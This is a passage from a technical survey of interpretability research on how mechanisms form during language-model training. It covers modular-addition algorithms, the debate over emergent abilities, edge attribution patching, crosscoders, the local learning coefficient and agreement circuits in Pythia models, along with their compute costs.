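The extra factor depends only on the distance between $a$ and $b$. Zhong and colleagues measured how independent the right answer's logit was of that distance, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their example network with constant attention scored 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. When they restricted each network to its three main circles, accuracy fell to 91.4% with constant attention but stayed at 100% with ordinary attention. With all its circles, the Pizza network can compensate for the weak spot of one circle by using another on which the numbers are spaced differently, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the weakness.

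Part of this evidence comes from outputs, because logits are outputs too. The two networks compute the same function only if we count just their top answers. The case therefore shows how much information right-or-wrong scoring discards, and also how much networks can differ internally even when their top answers match.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two algorithms here. They examined groups of neurons rather than single ones, looking at the values that enter the first layer of neurons, and they included two trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza, these values formed a flat disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same close match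 between the two designs. They also prove that the Clock's pattern cannot arise in this layer under certain conditions, and present evidence that trained networks nearly always meet those conditions.

They did find a different structure in a network without attention that receives the two numbers' vectors side by side rather than added together. It forms a torus (the surface of a ring) in four dimensions. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, argue that all of these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, which breaks the sum into a few coarser problems and combines the results. They compare this with a search procedure that stays the same whether the programmer stores the data in a linked list or a queue.

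The number of mechanisms therefore depends partly on how finely one describes them. Zhong and colleagues' two example networks still differ in their measured logits, but "two algorithms" may be too strong a description of that difference. Evidence about a network's internals can also fit more than one account. Accuracy played no part in settling the dispute, because it was perfect in all the networks that Zhong and colleagues compared.

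### Breakthroughs that an average hides

An average over examples can also hide when learning happens. Suppose a model learns 100 small skills, each suddenly and at a different time. The loss on the examples that need a particular skill drops in one step. In the average over all examples, that step is a hundredth of the size, so the curve looks smooth.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that ordinary training contains many such hidden steps. Its method for finding them, POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), divides the loss by token and by direction of movement in parameter space. Each parameter is one axis of this space, a checkpoint is a point, and training is a path.

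POLCA first selects a set of directions. At regular intervals along the path, it finds the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, excluding those it has already collected. (This direction is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.) Some of these directions reflect only back-and-forth movement, so the method drops any along which the average loss rose over the whole of training.

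The method then divides each token's change in loss among the remaining directions. For a token $x$ and a direction $b$, the share between one checkpoint and the next is approximately

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle^2 .$$

The first bracket is the slope of the token's loss in direction $b$, and the second is the distance the model moved in that direction. If the slope is −2 and the model moved 0.1, this direction accounts for a fall of 0.2 in the loss. The last term corrects for the curvature $\lambda$ of the token's loss, which Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate. Adding up these changes over training gives a separate loss curve for each token in each direction.

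In the last stage, a clustering program groups tokens whose curves in a given direction have similar shapes, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill. A token can belong to different groups in different directions, which makes sense if predicting it takes several skills.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. They first clustered the ordinary loss curves of single tokens, which requires only the model's outputs, and the groups largely matched each digit's position in the answer. But this clustering did not separate out the digits that depended on a carry from the column to the right. In the best group, 51.4% of the tokens involved a carry, about what chance would produce. In POLCA's best group, 97.3% did, and that group contained roughly three-quarters of the carry tokens that the clustering program had not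 set aside as outliers.

They also looked for groups whose loss accelerated most after step 1,000, by which time the average loss had levelled off. This was true of 35.5% of POLCA's groups, while clustering ordinary loss curves produced no such groups. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched English patterns such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

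The result for carries is convincing because Kangaslahti and colleagues knew in advance which tokens needed one. The 35.5% figure is weaker evidence. Every curve, even one that is only noisy, has a point where it accelerates most, so finding that point late in training does not prove that there was a sharp step. The figure also depends more on the choice of directions than the carry result does. Random directions still produced a group in which 90.2% of the tokens involved a carry, but only 3.1% of their groups had a late breakthrough.

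POLCA is also computationally demanding, since it needs curvature calculations and frequent checkpoints, and nobody has yet shown that it works on large models. It analyzes the parameters without intervening on them, so it can indicate when a skill developed and in which direction the parameters moved, but not which heads or neurons carry the digit.

### Jumps that the scoring rule creates

The opposite mistake is to assume that a sudden change in a curve means something sudden happened inside the model. The main dispute about this began with model size rather than training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted such an ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*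 (2023) that many of the reported jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if all ten tokens are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its score is $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | Score for the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

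When a test gives credit only for a fully correct answer, steady improvement in per-token accuracy can look like a long period of failure followed by sudden success. Quanta Magazine describes how Schaeffer and colleagues rescored addition problems by how much of the digit sequence a model got right, after which the apparent jump between model sizes became a gradual climb. The same effect can appear in a learning curve, which compares checkpoints of one model rather than models of different sizes.

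Other researchers have since found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored intermediate checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Besides accuracy, it used two continuous measures, the probability of the right choice and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. Accuracy and both continuous measures began to improve when the model's training loss fell below a certain threshold.

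*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change suddenly at the same time, and interprets this as a real reorganisation of the model. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that runs with different seeds sometimes fall into two separate groups. The average over seeds can then rise gradually even if individual runs do not.

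These replies make a good case that some jumps in behaviour are real, but they establish much less about mechanisms. A model might start to beat chance on multiple-choice questions because it has learned more facts, or because it has learned to connect an answer with the letter beside it. Either change would raise both accuracy and the probability of the right choice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, concludes that metrics explain some but not all of the reported jumps, and that it remains an open question which jumps reflect a change of mechanism.

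Combining easy and hard test items can also produce an apparent threshold when progress on each kind is smoother, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Together with POLCA's results, this means that a curve's shape doesn't reliably show whether the underlying learning was gradual, because gradual learning can produce a jump and a series of jumps can produce a smooth curve.

### What better tests can recover

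Much of this loss is avoidable. Instead of reporting only one average, a researcher can keep the result for every item, plot each type of item separately, record probabilities as well as right answers, and add items on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. In the agreement example, splitting the test items was enough to tell the two models apart. HANS revealed large differences between the copies of BERT from their answers alone, and Zhong and colleagues got some of their best evidence from the logits. These improvements take little work compared with analysing a model's internals, and a researcher who has not tried them has little reason to call a question unanswerable from behaviour.

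These methods require some idea of what to look for. HANS tests for three shortcuts, so a model that used a fourth could have passed unnoticed. Sometimes knowing what to look for is still not enough. In the addition experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues could label each token by whether it needed a carry, but the ordinary loss curves for tokens with and without a carry were still hard to tell apart.

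Models with different parameters can compute the same function. If two models give the same probabilities for every possible text, no behavioural test can distinguish them, however different their internals are.

### When a hidden difference matters

A difference in mechanism that nobody can observe in the outputs becomes important if someone trains the model further, edits it, or gives it inputs unlike those in the tests. Someone who will only use the finished model as it is can ignore the difference.

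A model with only two parameters is enough to show the effect of further training. Let its output be $u \times v \times x$. With $u = 2$ and $v = 3$, it computes $6x$, and with $u = 1$ and $v = 6$, it also computes $6x$. No input can separate the two versions. But a training step moves each parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to it, and the slope for $u$ depends on $v$, and the other way round. After one small step on the same example, the multiplier $uv$ changes by an amount proportional to

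$$u^2 + v^2,$$

which is 13 for the first version and 37 for the second. Two models with identical behaviour can therefore learn at very different rates from the same new data, here by a factor of nearly three. Matching learning curves up to today would not warn a developer of this.

The same edit can also have different effects on two models with equal scores. In the example of copying and suppression, if a developer removes the copying part from both models, one model's score rises by two points and the other's by five.

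When people claim that two models never differ, they usually mean that the models have not differed on any input so far. Before anyone tested them on HANS, the 100 copies of BERT looked almost interchangeable. This shows the need for a wider test, but users will always send a language model texts that no test included.

### Descriptions that leave out the machinery

Ignoring internals also has the advantage that the resulting description may apply to more models. Michaelov and colleagues found that Mamba and RWKV models, which have no attention heads, pass through the same n-gram stages as transformers. An account of those stages based on particular attention heads could at best explain them in transformers, so the behavioural description is more useful for studying the order in which language models learn the statistics of text. But because models with such different designs go through the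 same stages in the same order, the stages are weak evidence about what mechanism produces them.

Studying internals can lead to general descriptions too. McCracken and colleagues arrived at their abstract algorithm by examining neurons in several kinds of network. It led to the prediction that the number of frequencies a network uses for modular addition should grow only with the logarithm of the size of the number circle, and in their trained networks it did. So far, though, their description covers one arithmetic task in small networks, while the behavioural description covers far larger models reading ordinary English.

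## How is a mechanism followed through training, and at what cost?

The modular-addition networks were small, and researchers analyzed them after training had finished. To follow a mechanism through the training of a language model, they have to repeat the analysis at many checkpoints, and a method that is slow on one checkpoint becomes unusable on 154. Most studies therefore estimate the effects of interventions with methods that need little compute, then carry out real interventions only on the parts of the model selected from those estimates. Tigges and colleagues go through all the usual steps on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

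### Plotting the behaviour first

Two of their four tasks are subject-verb agreement and indirect object identification. In the third, Greater-Than, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. In the fourth, it reads a sentence such as "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" and should continue with "he".

The test sets are small, with 70 prompts each for the name and pronoun tasks and 200 for each of the other two. Scoring a prompt takes one forward pass, a single run of the model from input to output. Curves for all four tasks therefore take 540 passes per checkpoint, or 83,160 over the 154 checkpoints of one model. Even at 20 tokens a prompt, that is under 1.7 million tokens, fewer than a Pythia model processes in one training step.

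The curves show at which checkpoints it is worth searching for circuits. Before a model can do a task, it has no performance for a circuit to preserve, and Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from early checkpoints are generally not meaningful. They measure performance on the name and pronoun tasks by logit difference. The other two tasks have more than one right answer, such as every year from 33 to 99, so for these they subtract the total probability of the wrong answers from that of the right ones.

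### Building clean and corrupted prompts

Each prompt then needs a corrupted partner, as in activation patching. Writing the partners takes almost no computing, but the choice of partner determines what the search can detect. For the John-and-Mary sentence, Tigges and colleagues change the second "John" to "Mary", which reverses the right answer. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) change it to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. For Greater-Than, both teams change the last two digits of the starting year to 01, which pushes the model towards years that are too early for the original sentence.

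The method works best when a single token distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one and the two prompts match position by position. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* restricts its vocabulary to single-token nouns and verbs for this reason. It also uses 400 sentence pairs to find the important components and a separate 192 to evaluate them. Tasks with long or open-ended answers are much harder to fit into this format, which is one reason the same few tasks recur in this research.

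### Scoring every connection at once

The connections in a circuit are called edges. Each part of the model reads the outputs of all earlier parts from the residual stream, so every part has an edge to every later part. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 32,491 edges if each head's three inputs are counted separately. By the same count, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with 32 layers of 32 heads, has about 1.6 million.

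Testing every edge by activation patching takes one forward pass per edge for each prompt. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of parts, and each pass takes more computation in a larger model. The Pythia model has about 23 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small and 49 times as many edges, so patching them all takes about a thousand times as much computation.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, avoids this by using gradients. Let $z_u$ be the output of part $u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted one. If $L$ is the loss (here, minus the task score), then the estimated effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

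$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \,\nabla_v L.$$

The gradient $\nabla_v L$ gives the change in loss for a tiny change in each number that enters $v$, and the first bracket gives the size of the actual change. A single backward pass, which training also uses to adjust parameters, computes the gradients for every part of the network. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore supply everything needed to score all the edges, whether there are thirty thousand or a million.

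EAP's estimate can be badly wrong where the loss is flat. Suppose the task score rises by 1 as some internal value goes from 0 to 1, and then stays level. If the value is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, swapping in the corrupted value lowers the score by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over a series of blends between the two prompts. The blending takes place in the vectors that represent the input tokens. If $e$ and $e'$ are those vectors for the clean and corrupted prompts, the score becomes

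$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big).$$

Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$. If the value in the example passes through 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the other four. The average slope of 0.2 times the change of 3 gives an estimated drop of 0.6. The true drop is 1, so the estimate is still poor, but the search no longer misses the edge.

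EAP-IG's improvement over EAP varies by task. In GPT-2 small, EAP's circuits for agreement failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. This was partly because EAP gave too little weight to the connection from the input to the first MLP, which EAP-IG ranked highly. But on indirect object identification, scored by logit difference, both methods' circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 80%.

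### Keeping the smallest circuit that works

The edge scores are a ranking, and the researcher still has to decide how many edges to keep. The criterion is faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that the circuit keeps when everything outside it is corrupted. Hanna and colleagues compute it as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_C - b'}{b - b'},$$

where $b$ is the full model's score on clean prompts, $b'$ is its score on corrupted prompts, and $m_C$ is the score on clean prompts when all edges outside the circuit carry their corrupted values. With the logit differences from the earlier patching example, 3.5 on clean prompts and −3.5 on corrupted ones, a circuit that reaches 2.1 has a faithfulness of 5.6/7, or 0.8.

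A circuit's faithfulness depends on how the researcher corrupted the prompts. With swapped names, a circuit with no preference between "Mary" and "John" has a logit difference of 0 and a faithfulness of 0.5. With a third name that brings the corrupted score to 0, the same circuit has a faithfulness of 0, and reaching 0.8 requires a logit difference of 2.8. An 80% threshold may therefore be a rather different standard in two studies that use this formula.

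The formula is also unstable near the start of training. If the full model scores 0.1 on clean prompts and −0.1 on corrupted ones, a change of only 0.04 in the circuit's score changes its faithfulness by 20 percentage points. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* leaves early checkpoints out of its ranking of attention heads because of the same instability.

At each of the 154 checkpoints, Tigges and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance. They add edges in order of the absolute size of their scores, so that the circuit can include parts that work against the right answer. They find the smallest size by binary search, which tests the middle of the possible range, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. Searching from one edge to 5% of the model's edges takes about 11 tests in a model with as many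 edges as GPT-2 small and 17 in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia.

Binary search finds only approximately the smallest circuit. It assumes that a larger circuit is always at least as faithful, but adding a part that opposes the right answer can lower the score. Edges further down the ranking might also form a smaller circuit that nobody tested. A circuit can also reach 80% faithfulness while missing parts that matter, so completeness needs a separate test. Wang and colleagues tested for it in their original study of the John-and-Mary task by comparing the circuit with the full model under many different ablations. Tigges and colleagues note that researchers seldom do this because it is complicated and takes a lot of compute.

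### Finding out what the parts do

The researcher now has a list of heads, MLPs and edges but doesn't yet know what any of them does. Tigges and colleagues tested each head in a circuit for known roles. To test for an induction head, they gave the model a sequence containing a repeated segment and measured how much the head attended from a token in the repeat to the token that followed its first occurrence. To test for a name mover, they calculated what the head would output if it attended only to one name, and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens.

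Tigges and colleagues then use path patching to check how the heads work together. This form of activation patching changes one head's output but lets the change reach the answer only through chosen later parts of the model. It can measure, for instance, how much the S-inhibition heads affect the answer through the name movers. They divide this effect by the combined effect of all the heads that feed the name movers. If an unidentified set of heads took over the job, the ratio would fall. In the 160-million-parameter model, they calculate these ratios at every checkpoint after the circuit has formed. For the larger models, they use only about a third of the available checkpoints to save compute.

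*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* works with single neurons, where the case for estimating first is even stronger. It uses relevance patching (RelP), another gradient method, which treats the network's curved functions as straight lines during the backward pass to reduce noise in the estimate. The paper gives running times for Pythia-1b on one A40 graphics processor:

- scoring every MLP neuron at one token position takes about 40 seconds, or 2 minutes with integrated gradients
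- one real intervention, tested on an evaluation set, takes 1 to 2 seconds

Ablating each of the model's 131,072 neurons and then swapping its value between paired sentences would take three to six days for one token position at one checkpoint. The same two tests on all 128 attention heads would take less than ten minutes, so the paper tests the heads directly and uses estimates only for the neurons.

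### Comparing one checkpoint with the next

To measure how much a circuit has changed, Tigges and colleagues use Jaccard overlap. For circuits $A$ and $B$, it is the number of parts they share divided by the number of parts that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two circuits of 50 parts each, with 40 in common, have a Jaccard overlap of 40/60, or 0.67. The overlap falls when a circuit replaces its parts, but also when it only shrinks. In Pythia-1b, the smallest set of neurons that met the agreement paper's threshold had 42 members at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. All 21 were among the original 42, yet the Jaccard overlap is 0.5. The agreement paper instead divides by the size of the smaller set, which gives 100%. Reporting circuit sizes alongside the overlap would also remove the ambiguity.

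Overlap is a poor substitute for testing whether two circuits work in the same way. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") with one for naming the country of a capital city. The two circuits had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories. The equivalent test over training would be to keep only an earlier circuit's edges in a later checkpoint and measure the faithfulness. This takes little compute once both circuits are known.

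### What the whole search costs

A study of four tasks at 154 checkpoints needs 616 circuit searches for each model. Covering all six Pythia sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters takes 3,696 searches. The steps above determine how much work each search takes. The table counts passes for one clean prompt and its corrupted partner at one checkpoint.

| Step | GPT-2 small | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters |
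|---|---|---|
| Score the behaviour | 1 forward | 1 forward |
| Score all edges with EAP-IG | about 7 forward, 5 backward | about 7 forward, 5 backward |
| Search for the smallest circuit | about 22 forward | about 34 forward |
| Patch every edge separately, for comparison | 32,491 forward | about 1.6 million forward |

EAP-IG needs a forward and a backward pass for each of the five blends, plus one forward pass on each prompt to record its values. The search then needs two forward passes for each circuit size it tries. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so finding a circuit takes roughly 40 to 50 times as much computation as scoring the behaviour. Scoring takes very little, however, and finding a circuit takes tens of thousands of times less computation than patching every edge in the larger model.

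Attribution needs extra memory as well as computation for the passes. In an ordinary forward pass, the program can discard most internal values as soon as the next layer has used them, but for attribution it has to keep the outputs of every head and MLP, along with the gradients. Memory can run out long before the computation takes too long. Tigges and colleagues used only 70 John-and-Mary sentences partly because that number fitted more easily into memory.

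They ran their experiments over two months on eight A40 processors. They estimate that the work would take at most a month of full use of all eight, or 240 processor-days, and they expected to need only about a quarter of the machines' capacity in practice. They plotted learning curves for the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models but didn't search for circuits in them because that would have taken too much compute.

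The checkpoints also need considerable storage. At half precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so one checkpoint of the 2.8-billion-parameter model takes 5.6 GB and all 154 take about 0.86 TB. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the total is about 3.7 TB. A behavioural study needs the same files, however, and in either kind of study a researcher can download a checkpoint, analyse it and delete it before fetching the next. The mechanistic study is harder because the researcher often has to return to old checkpoints to test a new hypothesis.

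Human judgement is the part of this work that faster processors reduce least. The agreement paper built its final circuit in Pythia-1b by combining neurons that ranked highly under RelP with a few picked by hand using another method. It then dropped three of the 21 candidates, whose removal had little effect, leaving 18 neurons and one attention head. The paper acknowledges "several judgment calls" and does not claim that the circuit is the smallest or best possible. Such choices are acceptable for one circuit at one checkpoint, but few teams could make them at 154 checkpoints and be confident of having applied the same standard each time. The paper also limits its automatic measurements. It calls finding the exact number of neurons that meet its threshold "prohibitively expensive", so it tests sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 neurons and so on, and interpolates between them.

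### Tracing a component back to its training text

After finding a component, a researcher may want to know which training text produced it. Repeating the training run without each passage in turn would answer this, but it would require millions of runs. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimate the answer with influence functions. Let $\theta_h$ be the parameters of one attention head and $f$ a measure of how strongly it behaves like, say, an induction head. The influence of a training sequence $z$ is

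$$-\,\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_{\theta_h} f,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss. Training on $z$ moves the head against the gradient of $L(z)$, and the last term gives the direction that increases the behaviour. The score is therefore positive when the sequence pushes the head towards the behaviour, after a correction for how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

Even with an approximation to $H^{-1}$, scoring the whole training corpus was infeasible, so Chen and colleagues scored only the text from the period when the heads were forming. They therefore could not detect the influence of earlier text. To check the scores, they retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential sequences, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later, and duplicating those sequences made them form sooner. Removing or duplicating random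 sequences had little effect. For OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they calculated influence scores but did not retrain because it was too expensive. The evidence that high-scoring text causes the heads to form therefore comes only from small models.

### Crosscoders: following features without choosing a task

Circuit searches need a task chosen in advance, so they cannot reveal a mechanism that none of the chosen tasks uses. Researchers use crosscoders to look for whatever a model represents as it processes ordinary text. Crosscoders build on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. One feature might be active on plural nouns. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints would produce two unrelated dictionaries whose entries would be hard to match. A crosscoder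 avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints together.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints. Both checkpoints in a pair read the same text, and their internal vectors $x_c$ jointly determine one list of feature strengths $f$. Each checkpoint then has its own decoder, which tries to rebuild its vector from that list:

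$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\, x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^c_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt vectors plus a penalty on active features:

$$\sum_c \lVert x_c - \hat{x}_c \rVert^2 + \sum_c \sum_i f_i \,\lVert W^c_{\text{dec},i} \rVert.$$

The penalty encourages the crosscoder to use few features at a time. It also shrinks a feature's decoder vector towards zero in any checkpoint where the feature isn't useful, so comparing the lengths of these vectors indicates which checkpoints have the feature, without requiring a task. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is the length in the later one divided by the sum of both lengths. If the lengths are 0.2 and 0.6, it is 0.75, so the feature is stronger in the later checkpoint.

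To find out which features matter for agreement, Bayazit and colleagues estimate how setting each feature to zero would affect the model's preference for the right verb, again with integrated gradients. For each feature, they divide the size of that effect at each checkpoint by the total over all the checkpoints to get that checkpoint's share. In Pythia-1b, a feature for the word piece "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30.

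These shares use absolute values, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another appears to play a constant role. A feature with a tiny effect everywhere can also seem to belong entirely to one checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues reduce this second problem by examining only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. They then label those features by reading the passages that activate them most, which brings human judgement back into the analysis.

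A crosscoder that covered every checkpoint would need a lot of compute and storage. With 16,384 features and internal vectors of 2,048 numbers, each additional checkpoint adds about 67 million parameters. A crosscoder for three checkpoints has about 200 million, and one for all 154 Pythia checkpoints would have more than 10 billion, ten times as many as the model under study. Crosscoder training used 400 million tokens of text. Saving the vectors for that text at half precision would take about 1.6 TB per checkpoint, although a program can recompute them as needed.

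Bayazit and colleagues therefore used four checkpoints per model, which they chose using accuracy on agreement tests and the similarity of internal vectors between checkpoints. The crosscoder doesn't need a task, but choosing the checkpoints depended on a learning curve that measured accuracy on a task. A feature that is absent at 4 billion tokens and present at 286 billion could have formed at any time in between.

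They also used only the middle layer. Replacing that layer's vectors with the rebuilt ones mostly raised the loss by less than 0.2, even at early checkpoints, so the dictionary captures much of what the layer represents. It does not identify the heads or neurons that compute a feature, or the later parts of the model that use it. However, the same method worked on Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, and the features are easier to interpret than a list of edges. Ge, Shu and colleagues also applied crosscoders to Pythia checkpoints in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025). They reported that most features begin to form around the same point in training, while more complex ones appear later.

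### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) requires neither a task nor a dictionary. It measures how many ways there are to change a model's parameters slightly without making its loss much worse. Around a checkpoint $w^*$ at a minimum of the loss, take all nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume they fill. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the volume shrinks approximately as

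$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC.

For a model with two parameters and a loss of $a^2 + b^2$, the settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the loss is $a^2$, then $b$ can take any nearby value, and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. The model that computes $u \times v \times x$ also has a coefficient of 1/2 if its target is $6x$, even though both parameters matter, because raising $u$ and lowering $v$ can leave their product at 6. A low coefficient means the model has a lot of such freedom, and in this sense it is simpler than its number of parameters suggests.

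Nobody can measure the volume directly in millions of dimensions. Researchers instead let the parameters wander randomly near the checkpoint, with a force that pulls them back, and record how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(w)\big] - L_n(w^*)\Big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L_n$ is the average loss over them, and $\beta$ controls how far the parameters move. The estimate at each checkpoint takes many noisy training steps and depends on the step size and the strength of the pull. The theory also assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, but checkpoints from the middle of training usually are not.

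Hoogland and colleagues used this estimate in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024) to divide the training of a two-layer language model without MLPs into stages. They placed the boundaries where the LLC curve levelled off or turned, and compared the stages with changes in the model's behaviour and attention heads. The method can therefore suggest when to look inside a model even if nobody has a relevant test. But many mechanisms could give the same LLC curve, just as they can give the same learning curve.

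In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), George Wang, Hoogland and colleagues refine the local learning coefficient by letting only one head's parameters vary. This recovers some of the missing detail by giving each head its own curve. They can also measure the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code, to see whether a head is specialising in it. In their two-layer model, heads with different roles had curves of different shapes. The curves helped sort the heads into types, but researchers still need ablation or patching to find out what a head copies and which later parts of the model use it.

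## What changes inside a model while its score stays level?

The parts of a model that produce a behaviour can keep changing long after the score for that behaviour levels off. The most detailed evidence comes from subject-verb agreement. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues tracked agreement through the training of Pythia-1b and ten runs of Pythia-410m, nine of them from PolyPythias. They looked for the neurons that process the subject's number (singular or plural) and the attention heads that carry this information to the position where the model predicts the verb.

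### A score that is nearly level

The test sentences begin with phrases like "The guard near the doctors" and come in pairs, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. A pair counts as right only if the model prefers the right verb in both sentences. At steps 256 and 512, the models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject was. That would earn 50% if each sentence counted separately, but no model had reached 2% when scored by pairs. By step 2,000, or 1.4% of the way through training, the ten 410m runs had a median accuracy of 96.9%.

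From then on the score is nearly level, though the median falls to 91.7% by the end of training. Pythia-1b drops from 99.0% to 94.8%, or from 190 of the 192 test pairs to 182. Its errors at the end of training come from sentences in which the other noun differs in number from the subject. Yet its average preference for the right verb grows slightly stronger over the same period. Yao and colleagues call the drop in accuracy "somewhat mysterious". A researcher who sorted the test items by type would notice this small change in behaviour, but the changes inside the models are far larger.

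### Necessity and sufficiency

Both of the measures that Yao and colleagues use start from the agreement gap. Take a base sentence, "The key to the cabinet", and a source sentence, "The keys to the cabinet". The gap is the average over such pairs of

$$\log \frac{p(\text{verb that fits the base})}{p(\text{verb that fits the source})}.$$

For one pair of verbs, this gap is the logit difference. Let $G^{b}$ be the gap on the base sentences and $G^{s}$ the gap on the source sentences. In the fully trained Pythia-1b, $G^{b}$ is +3.48 and $G^{s}$ is −3.48, so the odds favour the right verb by about 32 to 1 in both cases.

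The necessity of a set of parts $C$ is the share of the gap that disappears when the researcher replaces the parts' outputs with their averages. Its sufficiency is how far the gap moves towards that of the source sentence when the researcher gives the parts the values they have on the source sentence:

$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^{b}}, \qquad \text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}.$$

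For example, ablating the small circuit that Yao and colleagues eventually found in Pythia-1b lowers the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity is 2.72/3.48, or 78%. Swapping in the source values lowers the gap to −2.29, so the circuit's sufficiency is 5.77/6.96, or 83%.

Necessity and sufficiency are measured on different scales. A part's necessity is 100% if ablating it leaves the model equally likely to produce "is" and "are", but its sufficiency is only 50% if swapping its values has the same result, because a full swap should make the other verb more likely. Yao and colleagues rate each part by the lower of its two percentages. They chose sufficiency over faithfulness because it is hard to decide what counts as outside the circuit for a single head.

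### Fewer neurons, though not steadily

At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject by their estimated importance. They then estimated how many of the top-ranked neurons were needed to reach at least 50% on both measures. The table gives the results for Pythia-1b and four of the ten 410m runs.

| Step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
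| Pythia-1b | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| 410m, seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| 410m, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| 410m, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| 410m, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

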